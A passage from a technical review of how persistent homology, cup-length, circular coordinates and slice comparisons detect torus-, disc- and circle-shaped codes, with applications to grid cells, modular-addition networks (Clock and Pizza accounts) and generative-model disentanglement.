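Computing voids requires tetrahedra, and 1,000 points have about 41 billion possible ones. Damrich and colleagues put the worst-case complexity at n⁶ for loops and n⁹ for voids, where n is the number of points. Researchers therefore often compute the barcode on a subset of points called landmarks. A common way to choose them is maxmin sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018) uses 50 or 100 landmarks from 1,000 points to find loops. For synthetic tori, *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) samples 1,000 to 2,000 points and uses 150 to 250 landmarks. 150 landmarks have only about 20 million possible tetrahedra. Using landmarks loses some detail, because the ends of a bar can shift by an amount that depends on how far data points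 lie from their nearest landmark.

These numbers suit tori whose parts are well separated. If the two planes of the flat torus meet at an angle of only 1°, the pairs of angles that the vector-sum disc would merge are at most 0.035 apart, and all the torus bars end by about that scale. Neighbouring points on a square grid of angles are closer than that only if the grid has more than 180² = 32,400 points, so a sample of 1,000 would look like a disc even without noise.

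No agreed threshold defines a long bar. Damrich and colleagues score a sample with m known holes by the relative gap (pₘ − pₘ₊₁)/pₘ, where pₘ is the persistence of the m-th longest bar. For the two loops of a torus, this compares the second-longest bar with the third. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) used a similar gap to decide whether simulated neurons had produced a torus. The gap can mislead if the data contain another real loop, because the third bar may then be as long as the first two.

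### Two circles and a sphere

A torus should have one long bar for connected pieces, two for loops and one for a void, as should two circles and a hollow sphere joined at one point. Ivshina and colleagues call the second shape "Mickey Mouse" and use the cup product to distinguish it from a torus.

The test uses persistent cohomology, which has the same barcode as persistent homology but describes each loop by a cocycle. A cocycle assigns a number to every directed edge so that the numbers add up to zero around every filled triangle. Around other closed paths the sum can be non-zero, and it then counts how often the path goes round a particular hole. The cup product of two cocycles α and β assigns a number to every triangle with ordered corners x, y and z:

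(α ⌣ β)(xyz) = α(xy) · β(yz).

On a torus, for example, we can lay out the two angles as a square grid and cut each square into two triangles along its diagonal. Let α be 1 on edges that cross the line *a* = 0° and 0 on all others, and define β the same way for *b* = 0°. The product is 1 only on a triangle whose first edge crosses the line for *a* and whose second edge crosses the line for *b*. There is exactly one such triangle, in the square where the two lines meet, so the total over the surface is 1. On the Mickey Mouse shape, the circles have no filled triangles, and the product is zero everywhere.

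The cup-length of a shape is the largest number of cocycles, of dimension one or higher, whose product is nonzero. It is 2 for a torus and 1 for Mickey Mouse. *Persistent Cup-Length* (Contessoto, Mémoli and colleagues, 2021) extends cup-length to sampled data by recording the range of scales over which a product stays nonzero. Of the five codes, the flat torus, the doughnut torus and the tensor code have cup-length 2, the angle-sum circle has 1 and the disc has 0. Cup-length therefore separates factorised from joint codes no better than Betti numbers do.

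Ivshina and colleagues wrote the first practical implementation. Their main test compared 1,000 points from a torus with points from a "Mickey Mouse", a sphere with two circles attached (1,200 points from the sphere and 400 from each circle). With 150 landmarks, both samples had the bars of a torus, but only the torus sample had an interval with cup-length 2.

Three further tests show why bar lengths alone are a poor guide. When a sphere was attached to the torus, the longest void bar belonged to the sphere, and the loops of the torus spanned the second-longest. When a patch of the torus was missing, the void appeared late and had a short bar, but the cup-length was still 2. Widening the tube in one place left long bars but made the cup-length interval very short. A short cup-length interval can therefore result from a distorted torus as well as from weak evidence.

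They also added random noise to 2,000 points on a doughnut torus with R = 5 and r = 2. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or less in each coordinate, they detected cup-length 2 in every trial with 150, 200 or 250 landmarks. At 0.3, they detected it in none of five trials with 150 landmarks, one of five with 200 and four of five with 250. This suggests that more landmarks can compensate for noise, but the torus was in only three dimensions, where noise does much less damage than in a large layer.

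Cup-length 2 does not prove a torus unless other conditions hold. The theorem of Ivshina and colleagues assumes a closed, connected, orientable surface, and concludes that it is one or more tori joined together. The number of loops then determines the number of tori. Their software counts modulo 2, where the Klein bottle also has two independent loops with a non-zero product. Repeating the barcode modulo an odd prime excludes the Klein bottle, whose Betti numbers are then (1, 1, 0). *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* takes a different approach, in which Betti numbers are enough to identify the activation manifold if it is orientable, is locally two-dimensional everywhere and has no edges or singular points. Mickey Mouse does not meet these conditions because its ears are one-dimensional and the point where the parts meet is singular.

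### Turning a loop into an angle

Circular coordinates give every sampled activation an angle, which can be compared with a variable to see whether that variable goes round the loop. The barcode alone does not show this, even when the loop is genuine. The algorithm in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* first picks a long loop bar and finds its cocycle using arithmetic modulo a prime, such as 47. It converts the cocycle to whole numbers, which works for almost any prime. It then smooths it by spreading the change as evenly as possible over the edges, without altering the total around any closed path. Finally, it adds up the smoothed values along a path from a chosen starting point to each activation. This total is the activation's angle, with 1 equal to a full turn.

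On the twelve-point circle, the first cocycle might be 1 on a single edge and 0 on the other eleven. Smoothing changes this to 1/12 on every edge, so the points get the angles 0°, 30°, 60° and so on. The starting point and direction are arbitrary, so an experimenter has to align them before comparing the result with a known angle.

The order of the bars by length does not show which variable each bar represents. On a densely sampled doughnut torus, the bar for the loop around the hole ends at √3(R − r) and the bar for the loop around the tube ends at √3r. The first bar is longer only if R is more than twice r. In an example in *Twisty Takens* (2018), the longest bar gave the angle around the ring and the second-longest gave the angle around the tube, but a thick enough tube would reverse the order.

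*Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) automates the comparison with known variables. Its method, CIRCOL, takes a list of candidate angles from the user and calculates how many times each candidate winds round each detected loop. It then selects the set of candidates that accounts for all the loops with the least total energy, the same criterion as in *Toroidal Coordinates*. For example, if the candidates on the flat torus are *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a*, their energies are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 4, so CIRCOL selects *a* and *b*.

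CIRCOL also reports candidates that do not wind round any loop and loops that no candidate explains. Grande and Meilă tested it on synthetic data, molecular simulations and recordings of head-direction cells. A torus has many possible pairs of angles, and the user's list of candidates supplies the outside information needed to choose among them. However, a match does not show that the code is factorised.

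### Noise in high dimensions

Noise usually affects every unit in a layer, including those that carry little information about the variables. If two activations are a true distance D apart and each of d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, their average squared distance becomes D² + 2dσ². For a circle of radius 1 with σ = 0.25:

- In 2 dimensions, points that should coincide are about 0.5 apart, and opposite points are about 2.1 apart.
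- In 50 dimensions, the corresponding distances are about 2.5 and 3.2.

In the second case all distances are similar, and random loops appear at the same scales as the real one. Damrich and colleagues found that above about 30 dimensions, the barcode of such a circle no longer showed the loop. In two dimensions, noise instead puts stray points inside the circle, which fill the hole early.

To fix this, they replace the distance matrix before computing the barcode. They link each point to its k nearest neighbours, which remain informative when longer distances do not, and then measure distance by random walks along these links. Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one point to another and back, with a correction for how many neighbours each point has. Diffusion distance compares where walks from the two points are likely to be after a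 fixed number of steps. A single false link across the circle has little effect on either measure because most walks do not use it. Shortest-path distance is much more fragile because one false link can become a shortcut.

Effective resistance and diffusion distance both easily detected the noisy circle in 50 dimensions. The torus was harder to detect. With 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than ordinary distance and diffusion distance did worse, though both did better than ordinary distance on a denser sample. The two measures also gave the highest scores on six gene-expression datasets known to contain cycles. But Damrich and colleagues have no proof that these distances overcome high-dimensional noise. They also report each method's results with its best settings for each dataset, which a user could not identify without knowing the true topology.

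More dimensions can also help. In their random-function model, Sansford and colleagues define the ambient intrinsic dimension as the total variance of the units' random responses divided by the largest variance in any one direction. It equals the number of units if they are independent and equally variable, and is smaller if they are strongly correlated. Sampled activations show the right topology if this number greatly exceeds log n, where n is the number of sampled points, and if sampling is dense and noise is limited. In their simulation of a circle with 1,000 points (log n ≈ 6.9), the loop became clear as the ambient intrinsic dimension rose from 3 to 8 to 20.

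The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the signal. In the experiments of Damrich and colleagues, the circle keeps its radius of 1 while every new dimension adds noise. In the model of Sansford and colleagues, new units also respond to the variable, so the signal grows with the noise and random errors average out. For a network, the number of units that carry independent information about the variables therefore matters, not the width of the layer. The condition also describes large samples. For 15,000 points and 150 independent units, the error is proportional to √(9.6/150) ≈ 0.25, but the theorem does not give the constant.

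### Missing combinations of values

No distance measure can make up for combinations of the two variables that never occur in the sample. If *a* always equals *b*, all five codes have the barcode of a circle. The flat torus becomes (cos a, sin a, cos a, sin a), a circle of radius √2, and even the vector-sum disc shrinks to its outer edge, a circle of radius 2.

Less extreme gaps have a gradual effect. Suppose the sample from the flat torus covers every value of *a*, but the difference b − a never falls within some range of width g. The sample is then a band with one loop. The complex closes the band into a torus once τ reaches 2√2 sin(g/4), the shortest distance across the gap. For a gap of 60° this is 0.73, so the second loop and the void appear late but still last until 1.73. For gaps wider than about 151° the torus never appears, because bridging the gap would require a scale above 1.73.

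In neuroscience, the length of a recording limits coverage. Ivshina and colleagues simulated cells that respond to an animal's position. With 1,000 seconds of movement, about 20 idealised cells were enough to detect the torus reliably, but with 250 seconds it took about 100. Coverage can still be good when behaviour is restricted. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) recovered a torus from the grid cell activity of mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. This can happen when a one-dimensional path winds round the torus many times without closing, and so passes near every point.

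### The torus of grid cells

The best-known application of these methods to the brain is to grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire when an animal is at one of many locations in a hexagonal pattern. Cells with the same spacing and orientation form a module. Because the pattern repeats, a module's activity should depend only on the animal's position within one repeating unit. Two angles specify that position, so the activation manifold should be a torus, even though the floor the animal moves on is not.

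In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this on six grid cell modules from three rats. They took the 15,000 moments with the highest average activity, kept the first six principal components and reduced the sample to 1,200 representative points. They calculated distances between points from the strength of links between near neighbours, then computed the barcodes using coefficients modulo 47. For comparison, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shifting every cell's activity in time by a random amount.

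While the rats foraged in an open box, all six modules had the four long bars of a torus, each longer than any in the shifted data. The pattern also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. The animal was not moving through the box during sleep, so its changing position could not have produced the torus. The comparison with shifted data is weaker evidence for the exact shape. Shifting destroys all coordination between cells, so a long bar shows only that the coordinated activity has a hole. Gardner and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic.

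Circular coordinates gave further evidence for the torus. Most cells fired around one location on it, and these locations stayed similar when the rats moved from the box to a wheel-shaped track. The average shift was 31.5°, compared with 135.8° after random shuffling. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted cell activity better than physical position did, both in the box and on the track.

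The two angles correspond to directions in the box that meet at 60°. This has a consequence for the kind of code. In an idealised hexagonal pattern, each cell's activity is a sum of three waves with directions 60° apart. If the first two have phases *a* and *b*, the third has phase b − a. With equal strengths, and up to rotation and scale, the module's code is

(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b, cos(b − a), sin(b − a)).

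The activity of an ideal grid-cell module occupies six dimensions, which matches the number of components that Gardner and colleagues kept. The last two coordinates depend on both angles and give an interaction share of 33%. Choosing a different pair of angles would not remove this interaction, because two of the three waves would have to depend on the same angle and so run in the same direction, whereas all three run in different directions. The activity therefore has the topology of a torus, but it encodes the two angles jointly.

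Ivshina and colleagues applied their cup-length test to the same recordings, using 500 landmarks. Of the 27 combinations of module, behaviour and recording day, 24 had original bars consistent with a torus, and 17 had a cup-length of 2. In those 17, the two longest loops spanned the longest void, which rules out the Mickey Mouse shape. In two of the other ten, the void appeared only after the longest loop had ended, so these two features never formed a torus at any one scale. The remaining eight had noisy barcodes, which may be due to small numbers of cells, mixed cell types or the use of fewer points, so they are not good evidence against a torus.

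A pass-or-fail result also hides large differences between modules. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, score how closely a barcode matches that of an ideal torus, from 0 to 1. For the void in the open-box recordings, with cells tuned to head direction excluded, one module scored 0.34 and the others scored between 0.56 and 0.86, although all had passed the original test. When di Sarra and colleagues shifted individual spikes randomly by roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, the torus disappeared while each cell's hexagonal pattern remained largely intact. The torus in the recordings therefore depends on the joint timing of the cells as well as on where each one fires. They attribute this to brain rhythms, and their simulated cells were closer to the real data when the simulation included such rhythms.

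Sansford and colleagues tested whether the torus also preserves distances. Two spaces are isometric, up to scale, if corresponding paths have proportional lengths. In data from the open box, they compared path lengths through the neural activity with three measures of distance between the rat's positions: ordinary distance in the box, distance after moving both positions into one repeating unit, and distance within that unit when paths can leave by one edge and re-enter by the opposite one. The third measure's relationship with neural distance was clearly the closest to linear. The relationship deviated from linear at long distances, which they think is probably due to errors in estimating the repeating unit. This is evidence of isometry in one environment, and Gardner and colleagues had pointed out that walls and landmarks can distort the mapping from physical space to the torus.

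Isometry with the flat torus would rule out a shape like the doughnut torus, on which *b* changes the scale of *a*, but it would not rule out joint terms. The tensor code has joint terms, yet every path on it is √2 times as long as the corresponding path on the flat torus, so the two are isometric up to scale.

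## Torus, disc and circle in modular addition networks

Betti numbers tell more when the candidate codes lose different amounts of information about the two variables. Modular addition is the best-studied case. A network receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 58, and has to output the remainder after dividing a + b by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Trained networks often place each number on a circle, at the angle

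θ_a = 2πfa/59,

where the frequency f is a whole number. At f = 17, for example, 7 sits next to 0, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59. A network usually learns several frequencies, each with its own circle.

Researchers have disagreed about the next step. The network could keep both positions, which gives the flat torus. It could add them as vectors, which gives the vector-sum disc, or add their angles, which gives the angle-sum circle. These codes have Betti numbers (1, 2, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) respectively, so topology can in principle be used to distinguish them.

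### The Clock and Pizza accounts

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and found that it relied on five frequencies. In their account, the embedding turns each number a into the sine and cosine of an angle θ_a. The attention layer and the feed-forward layer (MLP) then multiply these to form cos(θ_a + θ_b) and sin(θ_a + θ_b). The network gives each possible answer c a logit (score) proportional to cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is largest for the correct answer.

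These sines and cosines of the sum explained 93% to 98% of the variance along the ten directions that the output weights read from the MLP. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and argued that some networks use another one, the Pizza. They replaced the learned attention of a similar transformer with constant attention, which weights both numbers equally whatever they are. In their account, this network adds the two positions as vectors:

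(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b) = 2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

The direction of this point from the centre is half the sum of the angles, or the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative. Doubling the direction gives the sum in both cases. For example, angles of 0° and 90° give the point (1, 1), at 45°, and angles of 180° and 270° give (−1, −1), at 225°. Doubling either direction gives 90°, the correct sum. All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The method is named after the thin slices around these lines.

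A ReLU layer can approximately double an angle without multiplication, because it can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t.

The Pizza algorithm is weak when the two angles are nearly opposite, because the point is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Both the point's distance from the centre and the logits shrink by the factor |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. Using several frequencies can compensate for this. For example, two numbers that differ by 29 are 177° apart at f = 1 but only 6° apart at f = 2. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when restricted to a single circle and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

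They proposed two measures to classify other networks:

- **Gradient symmetricity** is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. It should be 1 if the network simply adds the embeddings. It was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.
- **Distance irrelevance** compares the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b to its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends mostly on a − b, as the Pizza predicts. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

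Zhong and colleagues found that increasing the proportion of learned attention moved networks from Pizza-like to Clock-like values. They also suggested that some networks use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

### How phases determine the shape

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues revisited the dispute using the two transformers and two simpler networks without attention, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings and passes the result to an MLP. MLP-Concat concatenates the embeddings before passing them to the MLP, so that each has its own weights.

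They examined the first hidden layer before its ReLU, where each neuron's value is called its pre-activation. The formula they used comes from McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. A "simple neuron" has the pre-activation

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

where the phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of *a* and *b* excite the neuron most. To find a neuron's frequency, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded its pre-activation for all 3,481 pairs and took a Fourier transform, which splits the pattern into waves. They then studied all neurons with the same frequency as a group.

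Their Theorem 4.1 shows how the phases determine the group's activation manifold. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, the pre-activation of a simple neuron equals

cos φ_L cos θ_a − sin φ_L sin θ_a + cos φ_R cos θ_b − sin φ_R sin θ_b.

Every neuron in the group is therefore a weighted sum of the same four functions, which are the coordinates of the flat torus. If the phases vary independently and the group has at least four neurons, the weights almost surely span all four dimensions. The group's activations then have rank 4 and form a torus.

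If φ_L = φ_R = φ in every neuron, the expression becomes

cos φ (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θ_a + sin θ_b).

Only two functions remain, so the activations have rank 2 and form the vector-sum disc, which is a linear projection of the torus. The rank also falls to 2 if the phases are unequal but differ by the same amount in every neuron, and the activations then form a disc with one of the angles shifted.

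The phases also determine whether the logits depend on a − b. A ReLU outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value. For a simple neuron, the second part is

|cos((θ_a − θ_b + φ_L − φ_R)/2)| · |cos((θ_a + θ_b + φ_L + φ_R)/2)|.

The largest varying part of the second factor is a wave in θ_a + θ_b, with phase φ_L + φ_R. Output weights with the same phase can isolate this wave, while the other terms cancel across neurons. If φ_L = φ_R, the output phase should be twice the input phase, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports this doubling in trained networks.

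The first factor explains the difference between the disc and the torus. If the two phases are equal within each neuron in the group, this factor is |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| and the logits have the Pizza pattern. If the phase difference is spread evenly across the group, the factor averages to a constant and the logits no longer depend on a − b. A torus in the first layer can therefore produce the outputs expected of a Clock without an angle-sum circle before the ReLU.

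### First-layer shapes in trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied PCA to one frequency group from each kind of network. For the two transformers, they used trained models published by Zhong and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the usual first-layer result in a separate analysis of 100 random seeds.

| Network | How it combines the embeddings | Variance in the leading components | Usual first-layer Betti numbers |
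|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | adds them | over 99% in the first two | (1, 0, 0) |
| Constant attention (Pizza) | gives both equal weight | over 99% in the first two | (1, 0, 0) |
| Learned attention (Clock) | weights them according to the input | over 99% in the first two | (1, 0, 0) |
| MLP-Concat | keeps them side by side | about 25% in each of the first four | (1, 2, 1) |

Unexpectedly, the Clock network's group formed a disc rather than an angle-sum circle. The results for the two MLPs follow largely from their design. MLP-Add applies the same weights to both embeddings, so φ_L and φ_R must be equal, whereas MLP-Concat can learn them separately.

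The first two principal components can hold over 99% of the variance even if the phases are not exactly equal. If the two planes of a flat torus are tilted towards each other until the cosine of the angle between them is k, these components hold (1 + k)/2 of the variance, which exceeds 99% when the angle is below about 11.5°. For a group of simple neurons with evenly spread phases, k is the average cosine of the phase difference. A group that looks like a disc could therefore be a torus squashed almost flat, which still separates (a, b) from (b, a). With only 59 values per angle, persistent homology could not detect the torus if the planes were less than about 3° apart.

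To compare phases across many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues introduced the phase alignment distribution. They trained a network from a random start, picked a neuron at random and recorded the pair (a, b) at which its activation was highest. A simple neuron's activation peaks where θ_a = −φ_L and θ_b = −φ_R, so both phases can be read from the peak's position. If the phases are equal, the peak lies on the diagonal a = b. They repeated the analysis using the centre of mass of each neuron's activation instead of its peak. According to the main text, they used 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but according to the appendices, they used 703 of each, or 2,812 in total.

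Neurons in MLP-Add lay exactly on the diagonal, those in the two transformers lay mostly near it, and those in MLP-Concat were spread all over the torus. The maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions, was 0.034 between the two transformers when calculated from the peaks, though another part of the paper gives 0.024. It was 0.289 between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. The transformer with learned attention was in between, at 0.124 from MLP-Add and 0.172 from MLP-Concat. These figures are stronger evidence that the two transformers have similar phases than that both simply add vectors. According to one appendix, the attention networks are far from vector addition.

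### Betti numbers in later layers

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed Betti numbers for each layer of networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 random seeds per model. MLP-Concat went directly from a torus in the first layer to a circle in the next stage. In MLP-Add and both transformers, the first-layer disc became a circle or another disc, and some discs remained in the logits. The two transformers gave nearly identical results, although the one with learned attention produced fewer discs after the first layer.

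Persistent homology may have misidentified the discs in the logits. In every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the shape had a small hole that the method had missed. They do not say how many cases they checked, so the proportions of discs and circles in later layers are unreliable.

Under the Pizza formula, such a hole can be very small. At a single frequency, the formula places each pair at radius |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| and angle θ_a + θ_b. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, so the radius ranges from about 0.027 to 1 and the 3,481 points form a ring with a tiny hole. With an even modulus, some pairs would be exactly opposite and would fill the centre. The same method of addition can therefore produce an ideal shape with or without a hole, depending on whether the modulus is odd.

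### Does the Clock code arise in practice?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The disc in the published Clock network is strong evidence against an angle-sum circle at that point in the network. The theorem adds no independent evidence, because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no products, and the angle-sum circle consists only of products. It therefore excludes the Clock by assumption, and the conclusion depends on how well the simple-neuron formula fits real networks.

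McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons in both MLPs and transformers are best described by first-order waves, which depend on *a* or *b* alone. Nanda and colleagues, however, had found that most MLP neurons, and two of the four attention heads, were close to second-order polynomials, which include products. The results differ partly because Nanda and colleagues analysed neurons after the ReLU, which creates a wave in θ_a + θ_b even from a simple neuron. This does not explain their result for the attention heads, because the heads come before the MLP.

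Other evidence also suggests that attention multiplies. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention network combine a simple term with a second-order term in a + b. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in image-generating models. The attention weights multiply the vectors they are applied to, so the signal already contains product terms when it reaches the feed-forward layer.

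The original measures also distinguish the transformers better than the phases do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity for all 59³ combinations of two inputs and an answer, instead of the 100 that Zhong and colleagues had sampled. The two transformers' values overlapped on both measures, so neither always separates them. But for gradient symmetricity, the maximum mean discrepancy between the transformers was 0.775, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of architectures. For distance irrelevance, it was only 0.208. The appendix calls 0.775 a very strong difference, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the transformers are very close under all measures.

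Distance irrelevance is weak evidence for a Clock, because a first-layer torus also removes the dependence on a − b. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks on concatenated inputs modulo 31. Every training method that led to delayed generalisation produced the usual computation with sines and cosines, and none produced the Pizza. A first-layer torus would give the same result, so this does not show that these networks form an angle-sum circle before their first ReLU.

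The evidence better supports a more moderate version of the claim. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both transformers have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. On this reading, Nanda and colleagues were right that the network computes the sine and cosine of the sum, and the disagreement is about how much of the multiplication happens before the first ReLU.

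The result may not cover every network that learns the task. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to perfect validation accuracy, and only 34% of them had circular embeddings. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. These proportions come from one set of training choices and might differ under others.

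### Overlap, merging and joint terms

The torus and the disc are both sums with no joint term, and differ only in how much the planes of the two numbers overlap. In MLP-Concat, the four equal components show that the planes are orthogonal, so the code before the first ReLU is factorised. In MLP-Add, the planes coincide. The network cannot distinguish (3, 5) from (5, 3) at any frequency, but it doesn't need to, because both pairs have the same sum.

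Neither MLP can have joint terms at this stage, so this comparison does not test for them. Before the first ReLU, both MLPs and the constant-attention network only multiply the embeddings by fixed weights and add the results. Of the four architectures, only learned attention can multiply information about *a* by information about *b* that early.

Suppose learned attention adds a small angle-sum circle to the disc:

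(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b, ε cos(θ_a + θ_b), ε sin(θ_a + θ_b)).

The first two coordinates still map all opposite pairs to the centre, but the last two now spread these pairs around a circle of radius ε. Any ε above zero changes the shape from a disc to a Möbius band, with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0) and an interaction share of ε²/(2 + ε²). In practice, persistent homology would probably miss the hole. In the Clock network's frequency group, all components after the first two together hold less than 1% of the variance, which would limit ε to about 0.14 in a disc of radius 2. The method failed to find similarly small holes in the logits.

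On a torus, topology would not reveal a joint term. Neither would the phase alignment distribution, because it reduces each neuron to a single position. The fits of McCracken and colleagues are more relevant, because a first-order fit leaves any joint term in the unexplained variance. It would also be easy to measure the exact interaction share of each frequency group directly, because the 3,481 pairs include every combination of inputs.

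## Comparing slices with one variable held fixed

If a network gives every pair of angles its own activation vector, the whole activation manifold has the same topology in factorised and joint codes. An experimenter who knows which values produced each activation can learn more by comparing slices of the manifold. A slice is the set of activations the network produces when one variable stays fixed and the other takes all its values. In a factorised code, x(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), so each slice with *a* fixed is a copy of the set that g traces, shifted by f(a). These slices have the same topology, size and orientation in activation space, and they lie at right angles to the slices with *b* fixed, so the experimenter can test for each of these properties.

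### The topology of slices

If the variables *a* and *b* form a product space X × Y, fixing *a* leaves a copy of Y, so the slices at different values of *a* are all homeomorphic. A continuous one-to-one code preserves the topology of the whole space and of each slice. If two slices at different values of *a* have different Betti numbers, then either the code merges some values of *b* or the variables do not form a product.

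For example, suppose that *a* controls how strongly a network represents *b*, as in the code (cos a, sin a, cos a cos b, cos a sin b). The slice at a fixed *a* is a circle of radius |cos a|. When *a* is 0°, the radius is 1. As *a* increases towards 90°, the circle shrinks and its loop bar gets shorter, so noise hides the loop before *a* reaches 90°. At 90°, the slice is a single point and the code no longer represents *b*.

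Matching slices are much weaker evidence, because fixing either angle leaves a circle in all five codes for two angles. On the vector-sum disc, fixing *a* leaves a circle of radius 1 centred on (cos a, sin a), and these circles overlap to fill the disc. On the angle-sum circle, every slice is the whole circle. Unlike the topology of the slices, the Betti numbers of the whole manifold at least distinguish these two codes from the other three.

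The Klein bottle also has matching slices, although no factorised code can represent it. Each slice at a fixed *a* is a circle of *b* values, but the circle is reversed after a full turn of *a*, which cannot be seen from any single slice.

The lengths of the bars add some geometric information. On the doughnut torus, the slices with *b* fixed have diameters from 2 to 6, so their loop bars end between 1.73 and 5.20. This variation shows that *b* changes the scale of *a*. But in the tensor code, every slice is a circle of radius √2 and every loop bar ends at 2.45, so the bars do not reveal the joint terms.

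### A topological score for generative models

Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology*, turned the comparison of slices into a score. They studied generative models, which turn a list of numbers (the latent dimensions) into an image, and wanted to know whether each latent dimension controls its own feature of the image. Most earlier scores required a second trained network, such as a classifier, or were tailored to one dataset. Theirs needs only the generator and a standard image network:

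1. Fix one latent dimension at a random value, vary the others at random and generate a set of images.
2. Convert each image into 64 features with VGG16, a pretrained image network.
3. Compute the relative living times of the sample, which record for what share of the distance scales it has no loops, one loop, two loops and so on.
4. Repeat this for other values of the same latent dimension and average the results.
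5. Compare the averages for every pair of latent dimensions, and group the dimensions whose averages are similar.

Steps 4 and 5 use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to move the mass of one distribution to match another. On real images with known features, it separated slices with different topology from similar ones better than ordinary distance did. The ratio of the distance between different slices to the distance between similar ones was 2.93, compared with 1.60 for an earlier method. The final score is the similarity within groups minus the similarity between groups. A supervised version compares the generator's slices with slices of real, labelled images.

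A cylinder illustrates the reasoning behind the score. Fixing the height leaves a circle, and fixing the angle leaves a line. A latent dimension that controls only height therefore has circular slices at every value. If the dimension also starts to change the angle above a certain height, the topology of its slices changes.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the score on dSprites, a set of simple images that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. A later variant of the β-VAE, a model designed to separate such features, came first with 23.5, while a model without this design scored 7.1. The original β-VAE came last on dSprites with 6.5 but first on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, with 15.1. Scores also varied widely between runs, and the β-VAE's score on CelebA had a standard deviation of 8.9. The supervised version of the score ranked the second-place model on dSprites last.

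Most of the rankings agreed with three existing scores. One of these agreements is weak evidence because it covers only two models, StyleGAN and ProGAN, and a random ranking would agree half the time.

The score is also less closely tied to the theory than its rationale suggests. Step 4 averages the slices of each latent dimension before any comparison, so the score does not directly measure whether those slices match. The latent numbers also have no holes in their range. If a generator is continuous and one-to-one, each slice over a bounded range is topologically a filled box, however much the features mix. Any loops must then come from merged points, sampling or sparsely populated regions. Zhou and colleagues do describe the holes they measure as regions of low density.

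They acknowledge that the score cannot separate two features whose slices have the same topology. They consider this unlikely for a complex dataset as a whole, but the slices for the two angles *a* and *b* do have the same topology, so their method would group the angles and treat them as one dimension.

### Recurrent networks that remember two orientations

Cueva and colleagues used the geometry of slices to tell a flat torus from a doughnut. They trained recurrent networks, each with 100 units that feed back into each other, to remember the orientations of two lines. Each network received one line, then a second after a delay. After another delay, it had to output the cosine and sine of twice each orientation. The orientations were doubled because a line looks the same after half a turn. Doubling them gives two angles, *a* and *b*, that each cover the full circle.

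The activity occupied about two linear directions after the first line and about four after the second. At the end of the second delay, the first three principal components explained 74% of the variance and the first four explained 93%. An ideal flat torus would give 75% and 100%, whereas a doughnut torus, which fits in three dimensions, would give 100% for both.

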